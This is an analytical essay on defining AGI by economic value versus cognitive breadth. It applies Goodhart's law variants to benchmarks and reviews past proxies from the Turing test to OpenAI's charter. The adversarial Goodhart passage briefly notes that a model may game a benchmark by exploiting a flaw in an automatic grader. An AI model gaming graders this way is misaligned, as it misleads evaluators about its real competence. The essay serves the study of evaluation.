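# Defining AGI by economic value: effects on measurement and research priorities

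## Two ways to define AGI, and Goodhart's law

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine with intelligence as broad as a human's. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the term caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who felt their field had settled for programs that do one thing well, such as playing chess. Researchers have never agreed on a definition. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), Musser credits the term with steering trillions of dollars of investment.

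An economic definition of AGI is based on the share of paid work a system can do, or the money it earns. A cognitive definition is based on the range of mental abilities a system has, or how efficiently it learns new ones. OpenAI's charter defines AGI economically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds puzzle-like tests for AI, defines it cognitively. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

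A company could pay thousands of accountants, paralegals, programmers and call-centre staff to record their work, then train a system on the recordings until it outperformed professionals at most of what employers pay for. The same system might need a hundred thousand practice games to learn a card game invented last week, which a twelve-year-old could pick up in ten minutes. It would be AGI by OpenAI's definition but nowhere near it by ARC Prize's.

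A defender of the economic definition may doubt that such a system could exist, because jobs constantly involve unfamiliar problems and a machine that learned so slowly would surely fail at many of them. Much of the dispute depends on whether this objection is right.

People already disagree about whether existing systems are AGI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Franzen (2026) tied the announcement to the charter's wording about valuable work in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. ARC Prize tested the same model and praised it, but declined to call it AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that more evidence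 about the machines will not settle such disagreements, because the rival definitions measure different quantities.

### What a score stands for

Nobody can measure general competence directly, so people measure a proxy, a quantity that stands in for it. In AI the usual proxy is a score on a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. An economic definition tends to involve two proxies: the benchmark score stands for performance in real jobs, and performance in real jobs stands for general competence. The charter's definition is sensible for someone who only wants to know what AI will do to employment, because that person is interested in paid work itself. Any problem arises when people go on to infer general intelligence from job performance.

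How well a score supports such an inference depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the property it is named after. Psychologists developed the idea for properties that nobody can verify directly, such as personality (Bean et al., *Measuring what Matters*, 2025). A test can fall short by leaving out part of the property or by letting something irrelevant affect the score, a distinction that *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) takes from the theory of psychological testing. For example, a benchmark of office tasks with complete written instructions leaves out the work of finding out what the client wants. If the graders favor neat formatting, that preference also affects the score.

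Benchmark builders have often skipped this question. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found some evidence of construct validity for 53.4% of them, as cited in Zhu (2026), *One Capability or Many?*. A benchmark's label is also a weak guide to what it measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models across 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often agreed as closely as rankings on two tests of the same capability.

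Paid-work benchmarks are partly a response to this kind of criticism. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) repeats their remark with approval. A test based on the documents lawyers draft is at least closer to the job.

A benchmark reaches saturation when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems. Akhtar and colleagues, in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), distinguish this from stagnation, where the leading models are also indistinguishable but their scores are not close to the maximum. Transfer occurs when training on some tasks improves a system's performance on others it was not trained for. The imagined office machine shows almost no transfer, so if training on paid work transfers well, nobody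 will build that machine by accident.

### Goodhart's law

A reliable proxy can become unreliable because people adopt it as a target. In the standard example, central banks in the early 1970s began to target the money supply, which they could hope to manage, in order to control inflation. Each country picked the measure of money that had so far had the most stable relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that the banks had picked. The British economist Charles Goodhart describes this episode in *Goodhart's law* (2018).

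At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart offered a rule to fit the pattern: a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The paper, *Problems of Monetary Management*, is easiest to find in a 1984 reprint. Goodhart meant the line as a joke, based on limited observation, and was surprised when social scientists began to use it seriously. Even a genuine regularity can collapse this way because, as Steele (1999) points out in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, it may depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

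The best-known version of Goodhart's law came later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". One of her examples was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less anybody can learn from it about a particular student.

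Neither wording explains why the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can affect a paid-work score used as a proxy for general competence, and several often do so at once.

**Regressional.** Suppose a company tries forty models on a set of paid tasks and buys the one with the top score. The winner is probably good, but it probably also got lucky because the tasks happened to suit it. In their simplest model of this effect, Manheim and Garrabrant write the score as the true goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for favourable noise. They regard the effect as unavoidable because every inexact measure has it.

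The size of the effect is easy to work out under simple assumptions. Put paid-work score and general competence in standard units, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across models. Suppose that the two are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8. Then

expected competence = 0.8 × score.

A model chosen for scoring 3 has an expected competence of 2.4. The shortfall is 0.2 at a score of 1, 0.6 at 3 and 1 at 5, so scores overstate competence most for the top models, which are the ones people look at. Competence also varies among models with the same score, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. A model that scores 3 therefore has only about a one in six chance that its competence is at least 3.

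This effect is fairly mild. The model that scores 3 is still more competent than one that scores 2 about 83% of the time, and anyone who knows the correlation can discount the score accordingly. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the regressional variant as seemingly the easiest to beat for this reason.

But the effect is mild partly because of the bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. When the tail is long, pushing the measure further can stop helping the goal or even harm it.

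The figure of 0.8 is also only an illustration. Estimating the real figure would require a measure of general competence itself. The nearest available number is from Zhu, who found an average rank correlation of 0.79 among twelve benchmarks, four of them economic, across 96 model configurations. But that number only shows how well the tests agree with each other, and all of them could leave out the same part of general competence.

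In the **extremal** form of Goodhart's law, a relationship that holds over the ordinary range can fail outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind is stronger than its designers allowed for. Among human professionals, doing short, well-specified tasks well probably goes along with being able to run a whole project, and a benchmark of short tasks relies on that link. A model that beats every professional at the short tasks is outside the range in which anyone has observed that link. Mitchell similarly argues in Scientific American that a machine that matches a human's exam score may not be able to do what that human can do.

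**Causal** Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated, but not because the proxy produces the goal, and someone then intervenes on the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but a system trained for length produces longer answers that are no better. In paid work, the equivalent might be polish. A consultant who takes care over the analysis usually takes care over the slides too, so graders can reasonably treat good slides as a sign of good analysis. That inference is no longer reasonable once a lab trains a model on slides.

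The calculation with 0.8 leaves this out because it only selects among existing models. A lab that trains on paid work changes the models, which can also change the correlation. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two school tests whose results correlate. If a teacher drills the general test-taking skills that help with both, the remaining correlation is likely to be lower, because it now depends on whatever else affects the scores.

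The same thing can happen to a paid-work score. Suppose the score is the sum of two independent parts: general competence, with a standard deviation of 1, and skill specific to the tested tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.75. The correlation between score and competence is then 0.8, as before. Now suppose some labs buy much more practice on such tasks than others, which doubles the standard deviation of task-specific skill to 1.5. The correlation drops to about 0.55. Although no model has become less competent, a model scoring three standard deviations above the new average has an expected competence of about 1.7, down from 2.4.

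If every lab had bought the same amount of practice, the correlation would have stayed at 0.8 and the ranking would have been as informative as before. But every score would have gone up, so anyone who interpreted the new scores using the old scale would have overrated all the models.

Both cases assume zero transfer, meaning that practice at paid work does not raise general competence. If it does, some of the gain in the score is real, and with enough transfer the correlation need not fall at all. We cannot determine from the arithmetic alone how much transfer occurs.

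In Zhu's data, release date alone accounts for about half the variation in the main factor behind the benchmark scores. Newer models are built with newer data, algorithms and training methods, and tend to be better at nearly everything. Part of the agreement between benchmarks may therefore come from general progress that raises all scores together, and that agreement could weaken if labs began to concentrate on one kind of task.

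The last variant, **adversarial** Goodhart, needs a second party with its own aims. A lab that enters a model in a paid-work benchmark wants a good result to show customers, while the people who build the benchmark want to know how competent the model is. The lab might hire professionals to write close imitations of the published tasks and train the model on those. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this variant with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. The model itself may also game the benchmark, for instance by exploiting a flaw in an automatic grader. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for that kind of strategy but expected later models to be capable of it.

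The builder and the lab can also be the same organisation. Goodhart observed that authorities often want to show that they have met the targets they set, so they may overlook some manipulation. A company that defines AGI by paid work, chooses the tasks and reports the score is in much the same position.

### Two kinds of harm

An economic definition of AGI could do damage in two ways. It could mislead people about what machines can do, if they mistake a high score on paid work for general competence. It could also misdirect research, by drawing money and talented people towards whatever raises the score and away from other problems, such as how to make machines learn quickly from few examples.

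Misleading measurement and misdirected research can each happen without the other. A paid-work benchmark might be accurate, and everyone might understand what it measures, but it could still lead a whole field to focus on office tasks. A misleading score might have no effect on research if labs would have worked on the same things anyway. Showing that measurement is misleading therefore requires comparing paid-work scores with performance on other tasks, while evidence of misdirected research has to come from looking at what labs fund and train on, and asking what they would have done under another definition.

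ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* makes both criticisms. It calls the automation of most valuable work a useful goal but an incorrect measure of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can "buy" skill at particular tasks, which hides how poorly a system generalises. On research, it argues that deliberate progress needs the right feedback signal. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* quotes a related complaint made by Raji and colleagues in 2021, that a misleading benchmark results in "misguidance on task design and focus". Raji and colleagues were criticising benchmarks presented as general-purpose, though, so their complaint applies at least as well to a test of general intelligence as to a test of bookkeeping.

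Cognitive definitions are open to the same pressures. A lab could generate thousands of practice puzzles in the style of ARC Prize's tests and train a model to solve those. Scores on such tests also depend on conditions that have little to do with the definition. One is the harness, the software around a model that determines what tools and memory it has during a test. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The model's best score was 62.7% with a plain harness that carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps.

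Even with the higher figure, the foundation did not consider Astra AGI, because the games, unlike the world, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals. ARC Prize thus treats its own benchmark as a proxy with a limited range. Labs can game the economic definition too, but this is a weak objection to it. The important questions are whether, under the same pressure, a paid-work score stops tracking general competence sooner than a cognitive score does, and whether it draws more research away from what general competence requires.

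## 1950 to 2021: tests passed without general intelligence

Paid work is the latest of several proposed proxies for general intelligence. Earlier ones included conversation, chess, naming the objects in photographs and drawing conclusions from short texts. Machines eventually did well at all four, but each successful system lacked many of the abilities that its success had seemed to imply. In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson made an early and detailed proposal to replace the Turing test with a test based on jobs.

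### Conversation

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. A man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. In what people now call the Turing test, the judge has to tell a machine from a person. Turing predicted that by 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of getting this right after five minutes.

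A conversation can turn to any subject, so a machine that can hold one should need almost every kind of knowledge and reasoning. People still treated the Turing test as a stand-in for human-level AI decades later. In 2002, the software designer Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $20,000 that no computer would pass it by 2029. *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (Nilsson, 2010) describes this as a bet on human-level AI, or something like it.

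The first public contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991, with prize money from Hugh Loebner. Ten judges, recruited through a newspaper advertisement, talked to six programs and four people. The organisers knew that the programs had no chance in open conversation, so they confined each one to a single topic. This removed the freedom to change the subject, which had made Turing's test demanding. The winning program's topic was "whimsical conversation", which made its non sequiturs look like jokes, and half the judges took it for a person. Shieber (1993), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, concluded that the competition had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome.

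Jason Hutchens, who programmed the 1996 Loebner Prize winner, later wrote an article called "How to pass the Turing test by cheating". A University of St Andrews lecture slide, *The problem with the Loebner Prize*, quotes him as saying that the game depends solely on fooling people, which can be very easy. Hutchens cited Joseph Weizenbaum's experience with ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning users' statements into questions. Some users thought it understood them.

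Critics of the Turing test more often complained about what it left out. *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* (Cohen, 2005) lists their objections that the test focuses too much on language and has no grounding in the physical world. The Loebner contests also measured something irrelevant to intelligence, because the judges' credulity raised the scores.

Large language models have passed a serious version of the Turing test. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had each judge chat with a person and a machine for five minutes and then pick the person. The judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73% of the conversations, according to the blog article *artificial general intelligence* (2026). The model needed instructions to play a young, rather introverted person who used slang, and without them its rate dropped to 36%. Since removing the persona didn't make the model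 less intelligent, it is hard to see how the test could be measuring intelligence here.

GPT-4.5 knew far more than any Loebner chatbot and could hold a sensible conversation on most subjects. But nobody could have left it to do an office job on its own, because it had no way of learning the job from one week to the next and was unreliable on long tasks.

### Chess

People who play chess well also seem able to think long and carefully. In 1958 Allen Newell and two colleagues wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem "to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". As late as 1976 the statistician I. J. Good thought that a grandmaster-level program would bring us very close to a machine more intelligent than any person. Both remarks appear in *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the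 risks of advanced AI.

Newell and his colleagues also warned, correctly, that there might be a trick to chess, a method as different from human thought as the wheel is from the leg. A machine that used it, they wrote, could play superbly without teaching us much about the mind.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second on special chips and scored them with a formula that its engineers had tuned with the help of grandmasters. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) point out in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that Deep Blue could not readily apply that skill to other problems without substantial reprogramming by humans. They make a similar criticism of Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Moving Watson to insurance or call-centre support would have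 required new code and people to score the relevant data, whereas a person new to the work would only have needed training.

The mistake was natural. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, warns that psychologists developed human tests to distinguish between people, so the results can mislead when machines take them. We can infer something about a person's mind from a chess rating partly because no person can examine 200 million positions a second, so anyone good at chess must be doing something cleverer. That inference failed once a machine could play by brute search, which is an example of extremal Goodhart.

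Chess may also have done the second kind of harm, to research. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) draw on the historian Nathan Ensmenger to argue that in the 1960s the game focused the field on deep tree search and minimax, which chooses the move that leaves you best off if your opponent always makes the best reply. Minimax suited chess very well, and researchers neglected other problems and approaches.

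John McCarthy, who named artificial intelligence in the 1950s, complained in a 1997 *Science* article, "AI as Sport", that competition and commerce had pushed science aside in computer chess. He agreed with researchers who called chess the fruit fly of AI, after the insect geneticists used to work out the basics of heredity. But he wrote that computer chess had developed as if geneticists after 1910 had spent their time breeding flies for racing.

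It is hard to say how much was lost. The main alternative we now wish people had pursued is learning from large amounts of data, but the computers of the 1960s and 1970s were much too slow for most of what it later achieved. McCarthy's point is more modest and easier to accept. Researchers got no credit in tournaments for trying to understand how people play well while considering so few positions, because a faster search won more games.

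### The term "artificial general intelligence"

By the time Deep Blue won, most of the field had stopped aiming at generality. Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, describes a shift from programs with general problem-solving ability to "performance programs", which were competent in only one area of expertise. He thought the field was about to return to general programs, which would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do.

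The phrase "artificial general intelligence" appeared two years later, in a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, quotes his definition. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it. He added that they should be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. His definition therefore combines a cognitive criterion with one that is close to economic. Gubrud evidently saw no tension between the two, presumably because he assumed that a machine that met the first would also meet the second.

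His paper had little influence on AI researchers. Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and others arrived at the same phrase independently around 2002, when Goertzel was looking for a title for a book of essays on machines that could think about more than one thing. Goertzel told Musser that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines at the time risked being thought a "nutcase". In a definition that MIRI quotes, Goertzel describes general intelligence without reference to jobs, as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited computational resources.

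Yet when Adams, Goertzel and ten co-authors tried to draw a roadmap for the field, they chose an economic goal, which they took from Nilsson. They considered it practically impossible to develop a comprehensive, fine-grained measurement of general intelligence, because human intelligence is so varied, and they wanted a goal that researchers with different theories could all accept.

### Nilsson's employment test

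Nilsson's 2005 article, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", proposed a test that measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can perform acceptably. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces the central passage and a sample of the jobs, which came from America's Job Bank, an official American listing. The sample includes computer programmer, paralegal and financial examiner, as well as roofer's helper, dishwasher, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor. The complete listing had more than 1,500 entries, according to Nilsson's 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*.

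Nilsson wrote that programs must be able to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform. He then clarified, in a passage that MIRI quotes, that the test concerns the capability to automate jobs, so employers need not actually replace anyone. Part of his reason was that many existing jobs will disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. This keeps the test from depending on wages, law and fashion. A machine that could do a receptionist's job would count even if every hotel preferred to employ a person.

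He preferred jobs to the Turing test because a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things that humans do, and jobs are a large and varied sample of those things. He also thought the employment test was perhaps more stringent. Its result is a fraction that can rise gradually from zero, so it can show partial progress, whereas the Turing test is pass or fail. It also leaves less room for the kind of trick that won the Loebner Prize, such as changing the subject, because a job like washing dishes requires a finished result.

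Nilsson expected some colleagues to object that the test was far too hard and that nobody would ever automate all those jobs. He answered by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things."

A MIRI essay suggested making Nilsson's employment test precise with a list of economically important jobs and a vocational exam for each, modelled on the written and driving tests for a lorry driver's licence. It acknowledged that hardly anybody could pass a long list of such exams. But it argued that many unusually able people could pass nearly all of them if they had a lifetime to train for each, and that a machine with general intelligence should be able to train itself much faster. On this reading, the exams detect an ability to learn. The essay ranked four possible definitions of AGI by apparent difficulty, with the Turing test as the easiest and the employment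 test as the hardest, and tentatively chose the employment test.

A company could cheat by building a separate program for each job instead of one machine that can learn any job, and its score would go up just the same. Nilsson saw this and argued against it. Adams and colleagues quote his call for "general-purpose, educable systems that can learn and be taught" any of the thousands of jobs that humans can do. He wanted researchers to start with a system that had as few built-in abilities as possible, though these would still be extensive and would have to include the ability to improve through learning.

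In his later history of the field, Nilsson described what such an education might involve. Turing had suggested in 1950 that simulating a child's mind and then sending it to school might be easier than simulating an adult's. Marvin Minsky added in 1961 that a learning system needs a graded sequence of problems, each solvable by fairly simple combinations of the methods it developed for the previous one. Nilsson also recalled a challenge he had set in 1996, to build a robot that runs errands in an ordinary office building for a year without going back to the factory. Knowing what the robot could sense and move, the occupants would give it any job that seemed reasonable, including jobs its programmers had never thought of.

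The errand robot has to learn unfamiliar tasks on the job, so a collection of special-purpose programs would fail the challenge. Nilsson advises researchers to raise the employment test score by building educable systems, but the score does not depend on whether they do. A score of 60% could come from one machine that learned 900 occupations or from 900 programs that learned one each.

Nilsson wrote that real human-level AI would necessarily imply that most paid tasks could be automated. That is very plausible, but using the test as evidence of intelligence requires the converse, that a machine or company able to automate most paid tasks must have human-level AI. In 2005 there was a good practical argument for the converse too. Writing a program for even one demanding job was slow and expensive, so nobody was going to do it 1,500 times, and anyone who reached a high score would almost certainly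 have found a general method. This argument weakens as the cost of adding another occupation falls.

Driving is a test of intelligence that is also a common paid job. MIRI observed that an AI scientist of the 1960s might well have taken a competent self-driving car as a sign of AGI, because roads are so complicated and unpredictable. Google got its cars to work partly by mapping almost every road in advance with great precision. This was a good way to build a self-driving car, but it meant that the task required much less intelligence than expected.

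### ImageNet

While Nilsson proposed measuring machines by the jobs they could do, the rest of the field was settling on data sets as its measure. In 2009, Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with about 20 times as many categories and 100 times as many images as the most popular earlier benchmarks. Li later described the project as an "attempt to map the entire world of objects" and called large-scale object recognition the north star of computer vision. Raji and colleagues quote both remarks and note that others took rising scores on ImageNet as a sign of progress towards general-purpose AI.

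The annual ImageNet contest ran from 2010 to 2017. Programs had to identify the main object in a photograph from 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's top five guesses. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto, later known as AlexNet, got 15.3% of the images wrong, while the runner-up got 26.2% wrong. The 2015 winner, a much deeper network from Microsoft called ResNet, got 3.57% wrong. A researcher who had trained himself on the categories and then labelled a sample by hand got about 5.1% wrong.

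A system that makes fewer errors than a person on a test set does not necessarily see as well as a person. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and three colleagues tested a much weaker claim, that existing models would be as accurate on new photographs similar to those in the original test. They built a new test set by following the original method as closely as they could, using the same website and labelling procedure. The models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, equivalent to about five years of progress.

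Recht and his colleagues found little evidence that years of competition had tuned the models to the old test images, as someone familiar with Goodhart's law might suspect. The models ranked in nearly the same order on the new images as on the old, and those that had gained most on the old test kept their gains on the new one. The more likely explanation for their lower accuracy on the new images was that the photographs were slightly harder, and that the models did poorly on slightly harder photographs. ImageNet scores were therefore still useful for comparing models, but were a poor measure of how well any of them could recognize objects.

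Raji and colleagues list several larger gaps between ImageNet and the world outside the test. Its photographs tend to have the object in the centre, unlike most scenes in life. About 45% of the images in the 2011 version came from the United States, while China and India together supplied only a few per cent. When researchers collected images with Hindi search terms instead of English ones, even the pictures for "spice" and "wedding" looked very different.

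The Chinese company Baidu also deliberately broke the contest's rules in 2015, which Raji and colleagues connect with its wish to advertise the result. But the organisers caught Baidu, and this one case of cheating misled people less than the honest comparison with human error rates, which nobody had to retract.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

Language researchers wanted a benchmark like ImageNet. GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, appeared in 2018. Its creators reasoned that a person who knows a language can use it for any task, so a program that understood language should do well on several different tasks. They combined nine existing tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing or whether one follows from the other.

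These tasks were not a systematic sample of the skills that make up language understanding. Raji et al. report that the creators collected about 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then dropped many for practical reasons, such as licensing problems or scores that were already too high. Most of the remaining tasks involved classifying single sentences or pairs of sentences.

Models overtook the human baseline within about a year, by the summer of 2019. By then the same group had prepared a harder successor, SuperGLUE, whose tasks included answering questions about a passage. Models from Google and Microsoft passed its human baseline in early January 2021. Microsoft announced that its model, DeBERTa, had reached "an important milestone toward general AI".

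A 2019 experiment gives a reason to be cautious about what such scores meant. Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen studied one of GLUE's tasks, in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second must be true if the first is. They suspected that models were getting the right answers by a shortcut, answering yes whenever all the words of the second sentence also occur in the first. This works most of the time in the usual data, but it fails for a pair such as "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer", where the judge and the lawyer swap roles.

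McCoy and his colleagues generated thousands of pairs like this and called the collection HANS. They tested models trained on the standard data for the task, including BERT, the Google model that had led on GLUE. BERT scored over 80% on the standard test. On the HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, every model did far worse than random guessing because it kept outputting "yes".

The standard test could not reveal the problem because it came from the same source as the training data and the same shortcut worked on both. When McCoy and his colleagues added examples like those in HANS to the training data, the models largely stopped making the mistake. One can take this as reassurance that the models could learn the grammar when the training examples required it. But someone had to identify the shortcut before adding those examples, and a benchmark score does not show how many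 other shortcuts remain unidentified.

The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than all these systems and easily handle the sentences that BERT got wrong. The failures of 2019 are therefore not evidence about what current models can do, but people misread the scores for reasons that had little to do with how weak the models were.

### Can any benchmark stand for general ability?

Raji and colleagues compare benchmarks such as ImageNet and GLUE to the museum in the Sesame Street book that gave their paper its title. The museum is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world, but its rooms follow no plan, with one for things you find on a wall and another for carrots. At the end, the Muppet Grover opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. They think that the benchmarks are also presented as covering everything and fail for the same reason.

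Their argument goes roughly as follows. Benchmark builders collect data at a certain time and place, from what is available, but general ability has no such limits. Understanding language, for instance, requires open-ended knowledge of the world. To represent such an ability with a finite set of tasks, builders need a principled way to choose them, such as a theory of what the ability consists of. The builders of the famous benchmarks had none, so a high score is evidence of ability on the benchmark's tasks and very little else. Adding more tasks does not solve this problem.

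Raji and colleagues wrote about "general" vision and "general" language understanding, and they expressly set AGI aside. But if a finite data set cannot represent all of vision, it can hardly represent all of vision and every other ability.

Being finite does not by itself prevent a benchmark from measuring general ability. Pollsters learn about millions of voters by asking a thousand, which works because the voters form a definite population and pollsters have a way to sample them at random. The real difficulty with a general benchmark is that there is no comparable list of everything an intelligent being might have to do.

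Governments keep lists of occupations, so someone building a test of paid work can sample from them and say which occupations the sample leaves out. In this respect, Nilsson's test has a better basis than ImageNet or GLUE, as do later benchmarks that use job tasks, such as OpenAI's GDPval. But a good sample of paid work only supports conclusions about paid work. The lists leave out unpaid work and jobs that do not exist yet, which someone will have to learn from scratch.

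Raji and colleagues recommend that benchmarks return to concrete, well-defined tasks in a known context. They quote Kiri Wagstaff's 2012 complaint that many researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. Testing whether a model can draft a contract that a law firm would accept is a good answer to Wagstaff, and might well satisfy Raji and colleagues too. The AI researcher François Chollet drew a different lesson in 2019. He argued for testing how efficiently a system learns new skills, not which skills it already has.

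### What the races produced

Competition on a shared test also has an impressive record of advancing research, including research with little connection to the test. The practice spread in the 1980s, when the American defence research agency DARPA began to fund speech recognition and machine translation on the condition that everyone work on common data with a common score. DARPA wanted to stop researchers from being taken in by attractive theories that did not work. According to Raji and colleagues, researchers who had been getting results twice a year could now run an evaluation every hour. Major breakthroughs were still rare, but anyone could see whether a change had helped.

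ImageNet is the strongest case. AlexNet's winning margin in 2012 persuaded much of the field, within a year or two, that large neural networks trained on graphics chips were the way forward. Raji and colleagues, who have good reason to play down ImageNet's influence, write that the current deep learning movement would not have been possible without it, and that BERT was first shown to work well on GLUE. ResNet, which won the ImageNet photo-labelling contest in 2015, let each layer of a network add a correction to its input instead of computing a fresh output, which made it possible to train very deep networks. The designers of the transformer adopted the same method, and it is now part of the language models that help to write contracts and computer programs.

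"Would not have been possible" is probably an exaggeration. Neural networks were already making large gains in speech recognition before 2012, so they would presumably have reached computer vision sooner or later. But ImageNet seems to have made this happen years earlier, despite being a poor measure of vision in general. This suggests that a misleading benchmark doesn't necessarily misdirect research.

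Neither chess nor ImageNet had a rule favouring general methods, so the difference seems to have come from the easiest way to improve at each. Chess programs improved most easily by searching faster and adjusting the formula for scoring positions, and most of that work was useless outside the game. ImageNet had over a million labelled pictures to learn from, so the easiest way to improve was to build a better learner, which could then be trained on other things. Nilsson hoped that jobs would also favour general methods, because there are too many jobs to program one at a time. Whether he was right depends on how much it costs a lab to teach a model one more occupation, compared with building a model that can learn the occupation by itself.

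## 2018 to 2026: "most economically valuable work" as a charter and a contract

OpenAI published its charter in April 2018, when it was still purely a non-profit. The charter defines AGI in a parenthesis, within a sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The wording describes work, but people read it as a description of intelligence from the start. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) quoted the phrase and explained that OpenAI wanted machines smarter than people. OpenAI has used both descriptions itself. Its web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* has nearly the same mission sentence, but describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

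The definition also affected when one of the charter's promises would apply. OpenAI promised that if another safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. To keep the promise, OpenAI would have to estimate how likely another project was to meet the definition within that time.

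### What the phrase leaves open

Nilsson's employment test measured the fraction of jobs on an official list that machines could do. OpenAI's wording has no such list and gives no unit for "most." Suppose an economy has 100 kinds of task, 60 done at desks and 40 done by hand. Desk workers put in 30% of the hours and earn $60 an hour, while manual workers put in 70% and earn $20. A machine that can do all the desk work and nothing else covers 60% of the tasks but only 30% of the hours. In every 100 hours, desk work costs $1,800 and manual work $1,400, so the machine covers 56% of wages. It is AGI if we count tasks or wages, but not if we count hours.

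The count of tasks depends on how finely the list is divided. If the desk tasks were merged in pairs, the same machine would cover 30 tasks out of 70, or 43%. Wages are probably the most natural reading of "economically valuable", but they have the odd consequence that the machine could stop being AGI because manual workers got a pay rise. If roofers and the other manual workers went up to $30 an hour, the machine's share of wages would drop to 46%.

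Whether physical work counts matters even more. Roofing and dishwashing are economically valuable in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI did not specify whether such work is included. The machine in the example covers everything if physical work is left out, but if it is included and work is measured in hours, no system without a body could qualify in that economy.

Unpaid work raises a similar problem. A parent who looks after a toddler earns nothing, while a nanny earns a wage for the same work. Under a wage-based definition, the share of work that machines can do would change if more families hired nannies, even if the machines stayed the same.

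"Outperform" is vague too. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asks which people a machine would have to beat, and how anyone could tell before employers had put it to work. It is also unclear whether a lower price counts as outperforming. A machine that drafts slightly worse contracts than a lawyer, for a hundredth of the price, might take most of the lawyer's business without being better at drafting.

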